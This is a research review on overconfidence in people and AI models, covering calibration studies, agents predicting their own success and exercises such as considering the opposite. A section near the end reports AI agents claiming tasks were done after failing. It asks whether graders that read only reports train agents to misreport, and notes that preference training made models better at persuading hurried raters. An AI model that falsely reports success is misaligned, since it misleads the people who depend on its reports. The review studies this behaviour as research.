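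In *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence*, Walters and Fernbach (2021) compared investors' memories with their financial statements. In one study, 144 people listed the ten trades that had affected their portfolios most, first from memory and then from their statements. They had forgotten 40% of the losing trades and 30% of the winning ones. They also remembered returns on individual trades as somewhat better than they had been. Each error separately predicted how far an investor expected to beat the market. In three experiments, Bauer (2024) also found that people remembered too many gains and too few losses.

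These correlations don't show which came first. An investor who already believes he is talented might guess that a half-forgotten trade made money. Walters and Fernbach therefore ran an experiment with 366 investors. Half looked up the returns on their two most important investments of the previous year, while the others looked up only the industries they had invested in. Those who saw their returns expected to beat the market by 5.8 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for the others. They also planned to make fewer trades, 13 a month compared with the others' 16, at a cost of $1 each.

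The experiment is the best evidence that memory contributes to overconfidence, although seeing old losses may also have hurt people's pride. Looking up the returns on two investments removed a little over a third of the expected advantage, and checking more investments might have removed more. Walters and Fernbach point out that biased memory of past performance probably can't explain why people are too sure of trivia answers or give ranges that are too narrow.

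People can also form flattering memories without any motive to deceive themselves. John Conlon, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposes that rehearsal can produce beliefs that only look motivated. Going over an experience makes it easier to recall later. If an investor enjoys telling friends about a winning trade and never mentions the losing ones, she will recall the winner more easily when she next decides whether to invest. Her inflated opinion of her skill is a side effect of wanting a pleasant conversation.

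Why people forget criticism affects what might help them remember it. *Selective Memory Equilibrium* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2024) shows mathematically that favouring good memories can keep a person overconfident indefinitely, much like a belief that no evidence can change. But if an employer combines criticism of one skill with praise for another, the employee may recall the whole conversation more often, including the criticism. That would reduce overconfidence caused by selective memory but would not change a fixed belief.

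### People who become well calibrated

Some people do avoid overconfidence. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported in 1977 that American weather forecasters gave well-calibrated probabilities of rain.

Forecasters of world events can also do well. From 2011, an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections and wars, and received Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Moore and others reported in 2017 that over three years the volunteers' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3%, and that training in probability reduced the excess. The organisers assigned the training at random, so there is good evidence that it helped. It is less clear how much the scores helped, because people who volunteer for a forecasting contest may be unusually careful to begin with.

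Chess players also get fast, clear and frequent results, so those features can't be enough to correct overconfidence. One difference is that weather forecasters give probabilities and later learn how well they matched what happened. Chess players get excellent feedback on their play but hardly any on their confidence, because nobody normally asks them beforehand how likely they are to win, and their ratings don't fall if they are too sure of themselves.

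Feedback on confidence also has to cover many predictions, because a single outcome can't show that "80%" was wrong. Suppose a forecaster says 80% every time and is right 70% of the time. After ten forecasts, she will typically have seven right instead of eight, which could easily be chance. After 200, she will have about 140 right instead of 160. A well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly less than one time in a thousand. That tally is too long to keep in her head, so she needs a written record, which also keeps her from forgetting her failures.

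Feedback also works better when the predictions are similar enough to group together. A weather office makes the same kind of forecast every day. A chief executive may decide on only three mergers in a career, and can find a special reason for each failure.

### Three kinds of feedback for a language model

When people say that a language model "gets feedback", they may mean any of three processes.

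| Feedback | What it changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Training update | The model's internal numbers | Until further training changes them |
| Result shown in a conversation | The text that the model uses to produce its next reply | Until the conversation ends or the software removes the text |
| Stored record | Text that software saves and adds to later conversations | As long as the software keeps and retrieves it |

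Training updates are the only kind of feedback that changes the model itself. As the previous section described, they can make the model's stated confidence more or less accurate, depending on what the training rewards. If a user tells a chatbot that it has the wrong date for a battle, the model usually doesn't change. It may give the right date for the rest of that conversation and the wrong one to the next user. The developer could later train the model on that conversation, but it might not.

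Within a conversation, a model has an advantage over the shop managers because the text of a bad result stays unchanged, even after two months. The model may still give that result too little weight, or far too much.

An AI system could remember its successes selectively without any motive to flatter itself. Suppose a chatbot's software saves a short summary of each conversation, and the summaries mention the problems the model solved but leave out its failed attempts. The next conversation then starts with a record that makes the model look more successful than it was. Unlike a person's memory, this record can be inspected by a developer, who can require it to include every failure.

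### Judging a performance after doing it

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, compared people with chatbots in five studies. In the first two, both groups predicted American football results and Oscar winners, then estimated how many of their predictions would be right. People were slightly underconfident about football, expecting to get 58.7% of results right and getting 60.6%, and overconfident about the Oscars, expecting to pick 4.3 of the nine winners and picking 3.7. ChatGPT's estimate for football was close to its actual score, while Google's Bard overestimated its score by nine percentage points. On the Oscars, the average estimate from Google's Gemini equalled its average score of 6.1.

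In the other three studies, participants gave one estimate before the task and another afterwards. In one study, they identified 20 quick sketches, as in Pictionary. In another, they answered 22 trivia questions that were hard to look up. In the last, they answered 30 questions based on unpublished data about a university. Each question in the last two studies had two possible answers.

| Task | Participant | Average right | Estimate before | Estimate after |
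|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
| 30 university questions | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
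| | ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

The full results are more mixed than the Carnegie Mellon University summary mentioned earlier, in which only the people adjusted their estimates. Claude Haiku's estimates became more accurate both times, and Claude Sonnet's became more accurate on the trivia questions. People's estimates did not improve on those questions. They ended up expecting fewer right answers than the 11 they could get by guessing.

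The direction of the changes is more consistent. People and Haiku lowered their average estimate after every task they did, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet raised theirs. Lowering an estimate improves it only if it was too high to begin with, so a person who lowers their estimate after any hard quiz will seem to learn from some quizzes and not from others.

The sketches provide better evidence that people learned something. People's average estimate barely moved, but the typical gap between a person's estimate and their score fell from 2.95 sketches to 2.36. People could also tell which sketches they had probably got right (an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.50 is chance). On the two sets of questions, the AUROC was only 0.50 and 0.52, so answering the questions told people almost nothing about how well they were doing.

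In an interview on the Psychonomic Society's *The overconfidence of LLMs*, Oppenheimer suggested that people notice whether a task feels easy or hard, and that models have no such feeling. This can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT's confidence ratings for individual sketches contained useful information that its final estimate did not reflect. The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as people's did (0.76), yet its estimate of the total rose by about three.

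Cash and colleagues conclude that the models largely fail to learn from experience. But no one told the participants which answers were right, except in a short practice round. The studies tested what people and models can infer from having done a task, so a model that fails might still respond well to a list of its mistakes.

### Keeping an answer and giving it up

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to disagreement, mainly using Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google. They asked it to choose between two possible latitudes for a city and measured its confidence from token probabilities, corrected for overconfidence. They then showed it invented advice, presented as coming from another model with a stated accuracy, and asked for a final answer. The advice agreed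 with the first choice, disagreed with it or gave no opinion.

They also varied whether Gemma's first answer remained visible. Across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it could not. Seeing the answer raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, even when the adviser gave no opinion and Gemma had no new information.

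Simple copying doesn't explain this. On an easy task, the researchers replaced Gemma's first answer with a wrong one, and Gemma corrected it about three quarters of the time. The apparent source of the answer mattered. When they told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model, it changed the answer about as often as when it saw none (33% and 31%).

Gemma also gave disagreement too much weight. Suppose a model is 80% confident in an answer and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

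(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

It should therefore keep its answer. But when Gemma's first answer was hidden, its confidence fell on average about 2.6 times as far as it should have. In this example, a drop that large would take the model's confidence from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch answers. Agreement moved Gemma's confidence by about the right amount.

Gemma even switched its answers to match an adviser with 50% accuracy, which is no better than chance on a two-option question. When its first answer was hidden, it usually switched unless its confidence in that answer was above about 77%.

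In an ordinary conversation, the model's first answer stays visible, so both errors occur together. In the experiment, they partly cancelled out. After disagreement, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was about 9 points too high when the answer was visible and 30 points too low when it was hidden. Which error is larger in a real conversation may depend on how forcefully the user objects.

GPT-4o showed both errors, and OpenAI's o1-preview also kept its answer more often when it could see it. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models keep visible answers because of a drive for self-consistency, as in people who come to like an option more after choosing it. The experiment shows that the answer's apparent author matters, but not that the model has such a drive. Models might instead have learned from human writing that people defend what they have just said. The researchers think preference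 training may cause the excessive deference, since raters often like being agreed with, but they did not compare models with and without that training.

Newer models have replaced all the models tested in both studies. Some models released in 2026 are much better calibrated, as GPT-5.6 Sol was when judging portraits, but we can't tell from a model's good calibration on a set of questions how it responds to being corrected.

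### Matching the cure to the cause

A shop manager and a chatbot may both overestimate their next score after a string of poor ones. If the manager has forgotten her poor scores, her employer can show them to her when she predicts the next one, as Walters and Fernbach did with investors. Showing a chess player her past results will do little if she already knows her rating and thinks it is wrong. She might learn more by writing down her chance of winning before each game and comparing a year's predictions with the results.

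Hiding a model's first answer, or presenting it as someone else's, could make the model more likely to reconsider, but it could also make the model abandon correct answers whenever a user objects. Gemma changed its answer in response to 85% of opposing advice when its first answer was hidden, compared with 39% when it could see the answer. Software could instead keep a complete record of how often the model has been right at each level of confidence and use it to correct the confidence figures that users see, without the model itself having to learn anything.

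Repeating the sketch experiment, but telling the model after each sketch whether it was right, would help identify the cause of overconfidence in models. At the end, the researchers would ask how many it got right. If its estimates became accurate, the original problem was a lack of information, and showing models their results would be a reasonable remedy. If a model with one right answer out of 20 still estimated 14 with the results available to it, more feedback of the same kind would be unlikely to help.

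## Are AI agents overconfident about their own work?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Someone who gives an agent a job needs to know beforehand whether it is likely to succeed, and afterwards whether it did. People make similar judgments about their own projects, and they tend to underestimate how long the work will take.

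### The planning fallacy

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. It means confidently expecting a project to go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. In 1957, planners expected the Sydney Opera House to be ready in early 1963 and cost $7 million. A smaller version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, studied students' own tasks rather than public building projects, whose promoters may quote low figures to get them approved. They asked 37 students when they would hand in their honours theses. The 33 who finished while the researchers were keeping records had expected to take 33.9 days on average, and took 55.5. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as possible, and fewer than half finished by that date. Their predictions were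 still informative, because students who gave later dates tended to finish later (a correlation of 0.77).

In a second study, students were 74% sure, on average, of finishing a piece of schoolwork by the date they predicted, but 37% did. Students who knew that the researchers would check their predictions were just as optimistic as the others, which suggests that they believed their predictions and were not just trying to look diligent. Researchers have since found the same bias in many kinds of personal and professional work, according to *Backward planning*.

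One explanation is that people focus on their plan for the current task. Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 3% about what might go wrong, and 1% about past problems. When the researchers asked about earlier delays, students tended to blame temporary circumstances, which made the delays seem irrelevant to the next task.

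The other explanation is wishful thinking. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* proposes that people enjoy expecting a task to be easy, and that this pleasure outweighs the average harm from planning badly. The theory fits evidence that paying people for accurate predictions reduces the bias, while paying them to finish quickly makes it worse. But a reward for speed might also make people plan in more detail, so its effect doesn't rule out the first explanation.

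People are less optimistic about others' work than about their own. In another study, people doing a computer exercise predicted they would finish in 5.5 days and took 6.8. Students who predicted when someone else would finish said 8.5 days on average. About half of these observers mentioned the other person's past record, compared with 2% of the people doing the work. Observers have no detailed plan of their own and little reason to hope for an early finish, so the difference fits both explanations.

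### Starting from the record

The usual remedy is the outside view, which means starting from how similar cases turned out and only then considering what is special about this one. The essay *Planning Fallacy* goes further and recommends asking how long similar projects took and ignoring what is special about the current one.

Buehler and colleagues tested a version of this with 123 students who had one or two weeks to do the computer exercise. One group recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work. Another group also worked out when they would finish this exercise if they kept to that habit, and described how that could happen.

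| Before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average error in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 |
| Recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 |
| Linked past work to this exercise | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 |

Recalling the past was not enough to correct students' predictions. Students who linked it to the exercise were no longer too optimistic on average, but their typical error was as large as before because some had become too pessimistic. Their past record was also a poor guide to the task, because they remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline, and predicting the same again would have been far too pessimistic.

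### Agents' predictions before and after the work

Studies of agents measure predictions of whether a task will succeed, while the studies of students measured predictions of when it would be finished. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark on which a typical solution changes about 100 lines of code in four files. A separate run of the same model then estimated the chance of success. In one condition this second run was given only the task and the existing code, and in another it was also given the finished changes. It could not run any tests.

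| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Success predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Success predicted from the finished code | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC from the finished code | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

All three models, which newer ones have since replaced, predicted at least twice as many successes as they achieved. Their estimates also separated successes from failures only slightly better than chance. Kaddour and colleagues point out that each model's estimates did this better before the work than after it. With 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that seeing the finished code helped.

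The researchers suggest that plausible code distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. In one example, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The copy that judged in advance gave it a 45% chance of success, because the agent might get the exact name of an internal option wrong. The copy that saw the finished code gave it 82% because the logic looked sound, but the code failed. This resembles how the students focused on their plans, although a single example can't establish the cause.

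Asking models from several companies would not have given independent opinions. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same result for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

An outside view, which ignores the code and predicts the model's overall success rate every time, would have scored better than any of these estimates. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded 35% of the time, so predicting 35% for every task would have given a Brier score of 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23, where lower is better. The model's own estimates scored 0.33 before the work and 0.40 after it. For Claude, the outside view would have scored 0.20, compared with 0.34 before and 0.36 after. For Gemini, it would have scored 0.17, compared with 0.77 and 0.65.

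This calculation uses the success rate on the same 100 tasks, which nobody could know in advance. A user would have to estimate the rate from earlier jobs, and could be misled if those jobs were easier. A constant 35% also doesn't help a user decide which work to check. But these agents' estimates helped little with that either, so a user would lose less by ignoring them than by ignoring the students' predictions, which followed the actual dates fairly well.

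### Confidence while the work is going on

Kaddour and colleagues also had a copy of each model review unfinished work and estimate the chance of success. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its true success rate. GPT-5.2-Codex's fell from 67% to 47%, and Gemini's from 87% to 67%. For GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini, the size of the fall was not significantly related to whether the task succeeded. Claude's fall was misleading, because its confidence dropped slightly further on the tasks it went on to complete (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points).

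Claude's estimate returned to 61% once the code was finished. Half-finished code has visible gaps, while finished code may look coherent whether or not it works. If the copies were reacting to how complete the code looked, their estimates would fall and recover this way even if they had no information about whether the code would succeed.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found a different pattern when agents rated their own chances of success as they worked. Ten models attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older set of software repairs, and estimated their chances after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete, and slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident.

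Only four of the ten agents were significantly better at telling success from failure after finishing a task than after their first step, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve as the agents learned more. Reasoning models were no better than the others.

The two studies' results may differ for the same reason that students were more optimistic about their own work than observers were. In one study, the agent judged its own work, while in the other a newcomer looked for signs of confusion. But the studies also used different models, tasks and instructions. Having the working agent and a newcomer judge the same unfinished work would show whether the judge's role matters.

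### What agents do with earlier failures

An agent that starts a new conversation usually has no record of its previous jobs, so it lacks the knowledge of past performance that makes the planning fallacy so odd in people. Barkan and colleagues gave models that knowledge by offering them nine programming contracts in a row and showing them their earlier contracts, code and results before each decision. A model could decline any contract. If it accepted, it earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. In the instructions, the researchers also warned the model that accepting a contract and failing meant it had been overconfident.

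The researchers chose the contracts so that a model could solve half of them, which meant accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose.

Claude gained by using its ability to tell which contracts it could complete, though that ability had not improved. Suppose a model accepts 70% of the contracts it can complete and 30% of those it can't. Its average profit per offer is 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3, or 20 cents. A model with the same ability that accepts every contract earns nothing.

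Claude's estimates fell less than its acceptance rate, and every model still predicted success more than half the time at the ninth contract. Some of the early overestimation may have been reasonable, since a model that normally solves 60% of such problems should start with an estimate near 60%. But Barkan and colleagues also tested models on all 1,140 problems in the benchmark the contracts came from, and every model overestimated its success there.

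GPT-4.1 resembles the students who recalled their past work and made the same optimistic predictions anyway. Working out what their record implied for the next task did help students, but the contract experiment did not prompt models to do this. Models also saw results only for the contracts they accepted, so the results could not have shown a model that it had become too cautious.

Newer models may still have trouble using experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports little evidence that models learned from playing a complex board game repeatedly. But that test measured how well they played, and a model could learn to expect a low score without playing any better.

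### Do models flatter their own work?

Models often favour their own work when they judge it. According to Kaddour and colleagues, Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that models recognise and prefer text they wrote themselves, and Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that a model may prefer its own answer even when that answer is objectively worse.

Mahbub and Feng's experiments suggested that whatever leads a model to a wrong answer also leads it to judge that answer correct. The pattern resembles human self-enhancement, the tendency to think too well of oneself, but this explanation is simpler. The same could happen with work that has no single right answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own staff's tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects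 of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of tests, which included a request for a graphic in the organisation's style. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph, while a human designer made a simple chart. If a model treats more information as better, it will make the cluttered version and also choose it over the designer's.

Models may also favour their own output because its style is familiar. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found in 2025, as Kaddour and colleagues note, that models also favour the output of other models from the same family. Familiarity easily explains this result, because models in a family often share training methods and styles. Self-regard could explain it only if it extended to related models, as people's self-regard sometimes extends to their family.

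Kaddour and colleagues tested whether their agents were overconfident because they favored their own code. They had two models judge each other's code on 25 tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own code a 74% chance of working and Gemini's 51%. Gemini gave its own code 72% and GPT's 91%.

GPT's preference for its own code was partly justified, because it succeeded 13 points more often than Gemini on the full set of 100 tasks. Moore and Healy calculated how much students overplaced themselves by subtracting the true difference from the believed one. By the same method, GPT overplaced itself by about 10 points (23 − 13) and Gemini underplaced itself by about 6 (−19 + 13). These figures are rough because success rates on the 25 tasks may have been different. Both models greatly overrated the other's code as well as their own, so self-preference cannot be the main cause of their overconfidence.

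Authorship can still matter in itself. In the experiment on changing answers described earlier, Gemma was more likely to keep a visible answer labelled as its own than one labelled as another model's. Researchers could apply the same method to finished work by telling a model that the designer's chart was its own and that its own chart came from a person. If the model then switched its preference to the designer's chart, that would resemble self-enhancement, while a continued preference for its own cluttered chart would point to style or a mistaken standard.

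### Sincere mistakes and false reports

Agents often report success after failing. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a test in which agents attempt office tasks across several business apps. In one analysis, agents claimed to have finished the task in 72% of Claude Opus's failures, 84% of GPT-5.4's and 91% of Gemini's.

Such reports can make "done" nearly worthless as evidence that a task is complete. If an agent completes 20 of 100 tasks and reports all 20 as done, along with 84% of its 80 failures, it will report success about 87 times, and only 20 of those reports (23%) will be correct.

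Zapier calls this false confidence, and it could arise in at least two ways. The agent may be miscalibrated, meaning that its best estimate of success is too high and it acts on that estimate. Or training may have taught it to report success whatever the result. If a grader reads the agent's summary without checking the work, "done" will often score better than "I could not finish the last step". Training can have this kind of effect. Wen and colleagues found that preference training made models better at convincing hurried raters that wrong answers were right, though they did not study agents' reports.

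Some false reports may come from neither. An agent that puts its chances of success at 61% may still write "done", because people usually end a message about a finished job that way.

The contract experiment gives some evidence of sincere miscalibration. Barkan and colleagues found that models nearly always accepted contracts when the chance of success they stated was above some threshold and declined them when it was below. The thresholds also fitted a consistent attitude to risk. A model that maximizes average profit should accept any contract with more than a 50% chance of success. One that requires 70% acts as if a lost dollar mattered 2.3 times as much as a gained one, since 0.7 × 1 ≈ 0.3 × 2.33. All the models were cautious in this sense, so Claude could decline half of the contracts and still overestimate its chances.

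But each model wrote its estimate and its decision on one line, with the estimate first. A model that had written "85%" may then have written "yes" because that was consistent with its estimate. Asking for the decision in a separate conversation would be a stronger test.

Other results point towards sincere error. In the software-repair test, the agents were told that they would be judged on the accuracy of their estimates and not on whether they succeeded, and they were still overconfident. The copies that reviewed finished code for Kaddour and colleagues had done none of the work, so they had no failure of their own to hide. And when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Hong and colleagues, it set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, which an agent trying to hide a mistake would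 be unlikely to do.

These results mostly concern estimates and judgments. An agent could give an honest probability when asked and still write a misleading final report. Several tests could distinguish overconfidence from misleading reporting.

| Test | If the agent is sincerely miscalibrated | If it has learned to report success |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a separate copy, shown the same record of the work, for the chance of success | The estimate is high for work the agent reported as done | The estimate is often low for such work |
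| Let the agent pay for a check before handing over the work, with a larger penalty for failure | It seldom pays for one | It often pays for one, then reports success when no check is available |
| Compare the report with errors the agent saw while working | The errors were absent or easy to miss | The report leaves out clear signs of failure |

The last test needs a comparison, because a careless agent might also leave a failed test out of its report. Researchers could count how often the agent omits successes. If it omits them as often as failures, carelessness is the better explanation.

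The most direct evidence would come from training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a grader that reads only the final report and one with a grader that checks the work. Suppose the first copy made more false reports than the second but, when asked separately, gave the same probabilities that its work was correct. It would then have learned to misreport, and the remedy would be better checks during training. Showing the agent its past results would do little. If the first copy's probabilities were also higher, training would have made its estimates worse as well, and asking the agent how sure it was would no longer reveal the problem.

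## Do premortems and considering the opposite work on people?

A record of past results can correct overconfidence, but people often have to make judgments without one, such as about a merger or a new product. Psychologists have therefore looked for exercises for people to do before committing themselves. One is considering the opposite, in which a person lists reasons their judgment might be wrong. Another is the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. Both should help if people are overconfident because they neglect ways of being wrong, as Moore proposes.

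### When lower confidence makes calibration worse

Almost any exercise that makes people think about failure is likely to lower their confidence. Whether that improves their calibration depends on which judgments they become less confident in, and by how much.

Suppose a woman answers 100 questions. She is 90% confident and 90% accurate on the 80 familiar ones, and 80% confident but 60% accurate on the 20 unfamiliar ones. The table shows what happens if an exercise lowers her confidence without changing her answers.

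| Change in confidence | Average confidence | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 84% | 0.04 | 0.128 |
| 10 points lower on every question | 78% | 84% | 0.10 | 0.130 |
| 20 points lower on unfamiliar questions only | 84% | 84% | 0 | 0.120 |

The general drop turns four points of overconfidence into six points of underconfidence, and worsens the calibration error and the Brier score. Her confidence is now more accurate on the unfamiliar questions, but she doubts answers to the familiar ones that she had judged correctly. The selective drop removes the calibration error.

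Average confidence fell by 10 points in the second row and by 4 in the third, so a study that measured only this drop would make the wrong exercise look better. To find out whether an exercise improves calibration, researchers have to compare confidence with results, and should preferably include some tasks on which people were not already overconfident.

### Listing reasons against an answer

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 73 volunteers in Oregon general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers answered ten questions in the usual way, choosing an answer and stating how likely it was to be right. For ten more, they filled in a table with reasons for and against each answer and rated the strength of every reason from 1 to 7 before choosing an answer and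 stating their confidence.

| | Usual way | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Penalty for miscalibration | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Overconfidence fell by 6.3 points. About four of those points came from higher accuracy, which could be due to chance, and only about two from lower confidence.

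The penalty for miscalibration, which is one part of the Brier score, fell below the roughly 0.015 it would have reached if the gap between confidence and accuracy had shrunk by the same 6.3 points at every level of confidence. Volunteers reported 100% confidence less often and 50% confidence more often, and hardly changed how often they gave the figures in between. Claiming certainty less often was sensible, because earlier research had found that people are wrong about 20% of the time when they claim to be certain.

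A second experiment, with 200 volunteers, tested which reasons mattered. Everyone answered 30 questions in the usual way. For another 30, they chose an answer, wrote down one or two reasons and then stated their confidence. Writing one reason for the answer changed almost nothing (overconfidence was 9.4 points, compared with 9.8 before). Writing one reason against it reduced overconfidence from 7.4 points to 5.2. That drop could be due to chance, but the miscalibration penalty fell significantly, from 0.015 to 0.009.

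Writing a reason in favour of an answer did not help, which suggests that the exercise does more than make people try harder. Koriat and colleagues conclude that people already think of supporting reasons unprompted. Contradicting reasons are harder to find, and 11 of the 66 people who had to supply them wrote only or mostly supporting ones. A third group wrote one reason of each kind and did not clearly improve. Their reasons against an answer often only qualified their reasons for it.

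### Better judgment or a hint?

One result suggests that the volunteers were not weighing the objections they wrote. In the first experiment, the stronger a person's reasons for the chosen answer, the more confident they were (a correlation of 0.56), but confidence had almost no relation to the strength of the reasons against the chosen answer (0.00) or for the rejected one (0.03). Koriat and colleagues infer that the exercise makes people less confident in general, but that they still rely on supporting evidence to decide how sure to be about a particular question.

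*Categorical Confidence* (1983) suggests that the methods that had reduced overconfidence, including feedback and asking people for reasons that contradict their answers, may have worked only by hinting that people should lower their confidence ratings. Someone who has to explain why she might be wrong can guess that the researcher thinks she is too sure of herself. The same hint would worsen her calibration on questions where she was already well calibrated.

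Research on other biases gives some reason to think that asking people to consider the opposite does more than hint at what the researcher wants. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, studied how people assess new evidence on social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. People told to consider the opposite showed less bias than people told only to be as fair and unbiased as possible. For example, someone who favours a policy might ask whether she would find a study of it equally convincing if the results had gone the other way. Telling people to be unbiased makes the researcher's wishes at least as obvious, so considering the opposite probably helped them think of something they would have missed.

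Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found a similar benefit for experts making numerical estimates. Such estimates tend to drift towards any figure suggested beforehand, a bias called anchoring. The suggested figure influenced the experts less when they listed arguments against it. Neither study was about calibration, however, and a person can give a less biased estimate while remaining too sure of it.

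### Listing what one does not know

A person can also be wrong because they lack information, and that information may favour any of the possible answers. Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (*Known Unknowns*, 2015) proposed that people are overconfident partly because they overlook what they don't know. In their first study, 134 students answered trivia questions, gave reasons for their confidence on three of them, and later rated how much each reason concerned something unknown. Students whose reasons were more about unknowns were less overconfident, though no more accurate.

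This is close to the test of Moore's theory suggested earlier, in which researchers would measure neglect separately from overconfidence. The result fits the theory, but it doesn't show whether the neglect or the overconfidence came first. A student who already felt unsure might have been more likely to mention missing information.

The second study therefore assigned the exercises at random. It gave 254 students eight questions with four possible answers each, such as which of four cars had the largest engine. One group wrote two reasons in favour of an option they had rejected. Another listed two things they did not know that would help them choose, such as what kind of car a Mazda CX-5 is.

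| Exercise | Right | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 61.1% | 23.5 points |
| Reasons for another answer | 44.2% | 61.4% | 17.2 points |
| Things they did not know | 41.3% | 56.8% | 15.5 points |

Considering another answer did not lower people's confidence, but it made them more accurate, presumably because some of them switched to a better answer. Its effect on overconfidence was only statistically marginal. Considering the unknowns lowered confidence and had a statistically clear effect on overconfidence.

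Hard questions can produce overconfidence on their own, so the third study drew its questions at random from a database of more than 778,000. The 250 participants answered ten questions without an exercise and ten with one. Overconfidence fell from 5.5 points to 0.8 after people considered unknowns, and from 4.5 points to 3.4 after they considered another answer. The second reduction could be due to chance. So could the difference between the two reductions, which means the study doesn't establish that considering unknowns is better. Accuracy hardly changed in either group. Across these studies, the classic exercise helped less than it had in 1980, and it worked in a different way each time.

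Walters and colleagues also checked for the problem in the opening example. Without any exercise, people were overconfident on four subjects, including calories and atomic weights, and well calibrated or underconfident on five, including state populations and distances from Kansas City. Considering unknowns cut overconfidence on the first group from 15.3 points to 6.8. It raised underconfidence on the second group only slightly, from 2.6 points to 3.9.

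This is the best evidence that such an exercise lowers confidence mainly where it is too high, but it isn't conclusive. The difference between the two effects narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.063). Participants also always did the exercise second. Julia Minson and Christopher Umphres have found that people become less confident over a series of numerical estimates, so part of the drop might have happened without the exercise. But the group that considered other answers also did so second, and its confidence fell by only two points, compared with five for the group that considered unknowns.

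Listing what they don't know can only remind people of gaps they are able to recognise. Walters and colleagues give the example of judging whether a country has nuclear weapons. An analyst who forgot to ask about enriched uranium may think of it while making the list, but only if she already knows that nuclear weapons need it.

### Can too many objections backfire?

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) reported that listing many objections can be less helpful than listing a few for reducing hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one would have predicted it. In the paper's second experiment, 79 students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The researchers told most of them that one side had won and asked how likely they would have thought that result beforehand. Some of these students first listed ways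 the other side could have won.

| What students knew and did | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Did not know who won | 48% |
| Knew who won | 58% |
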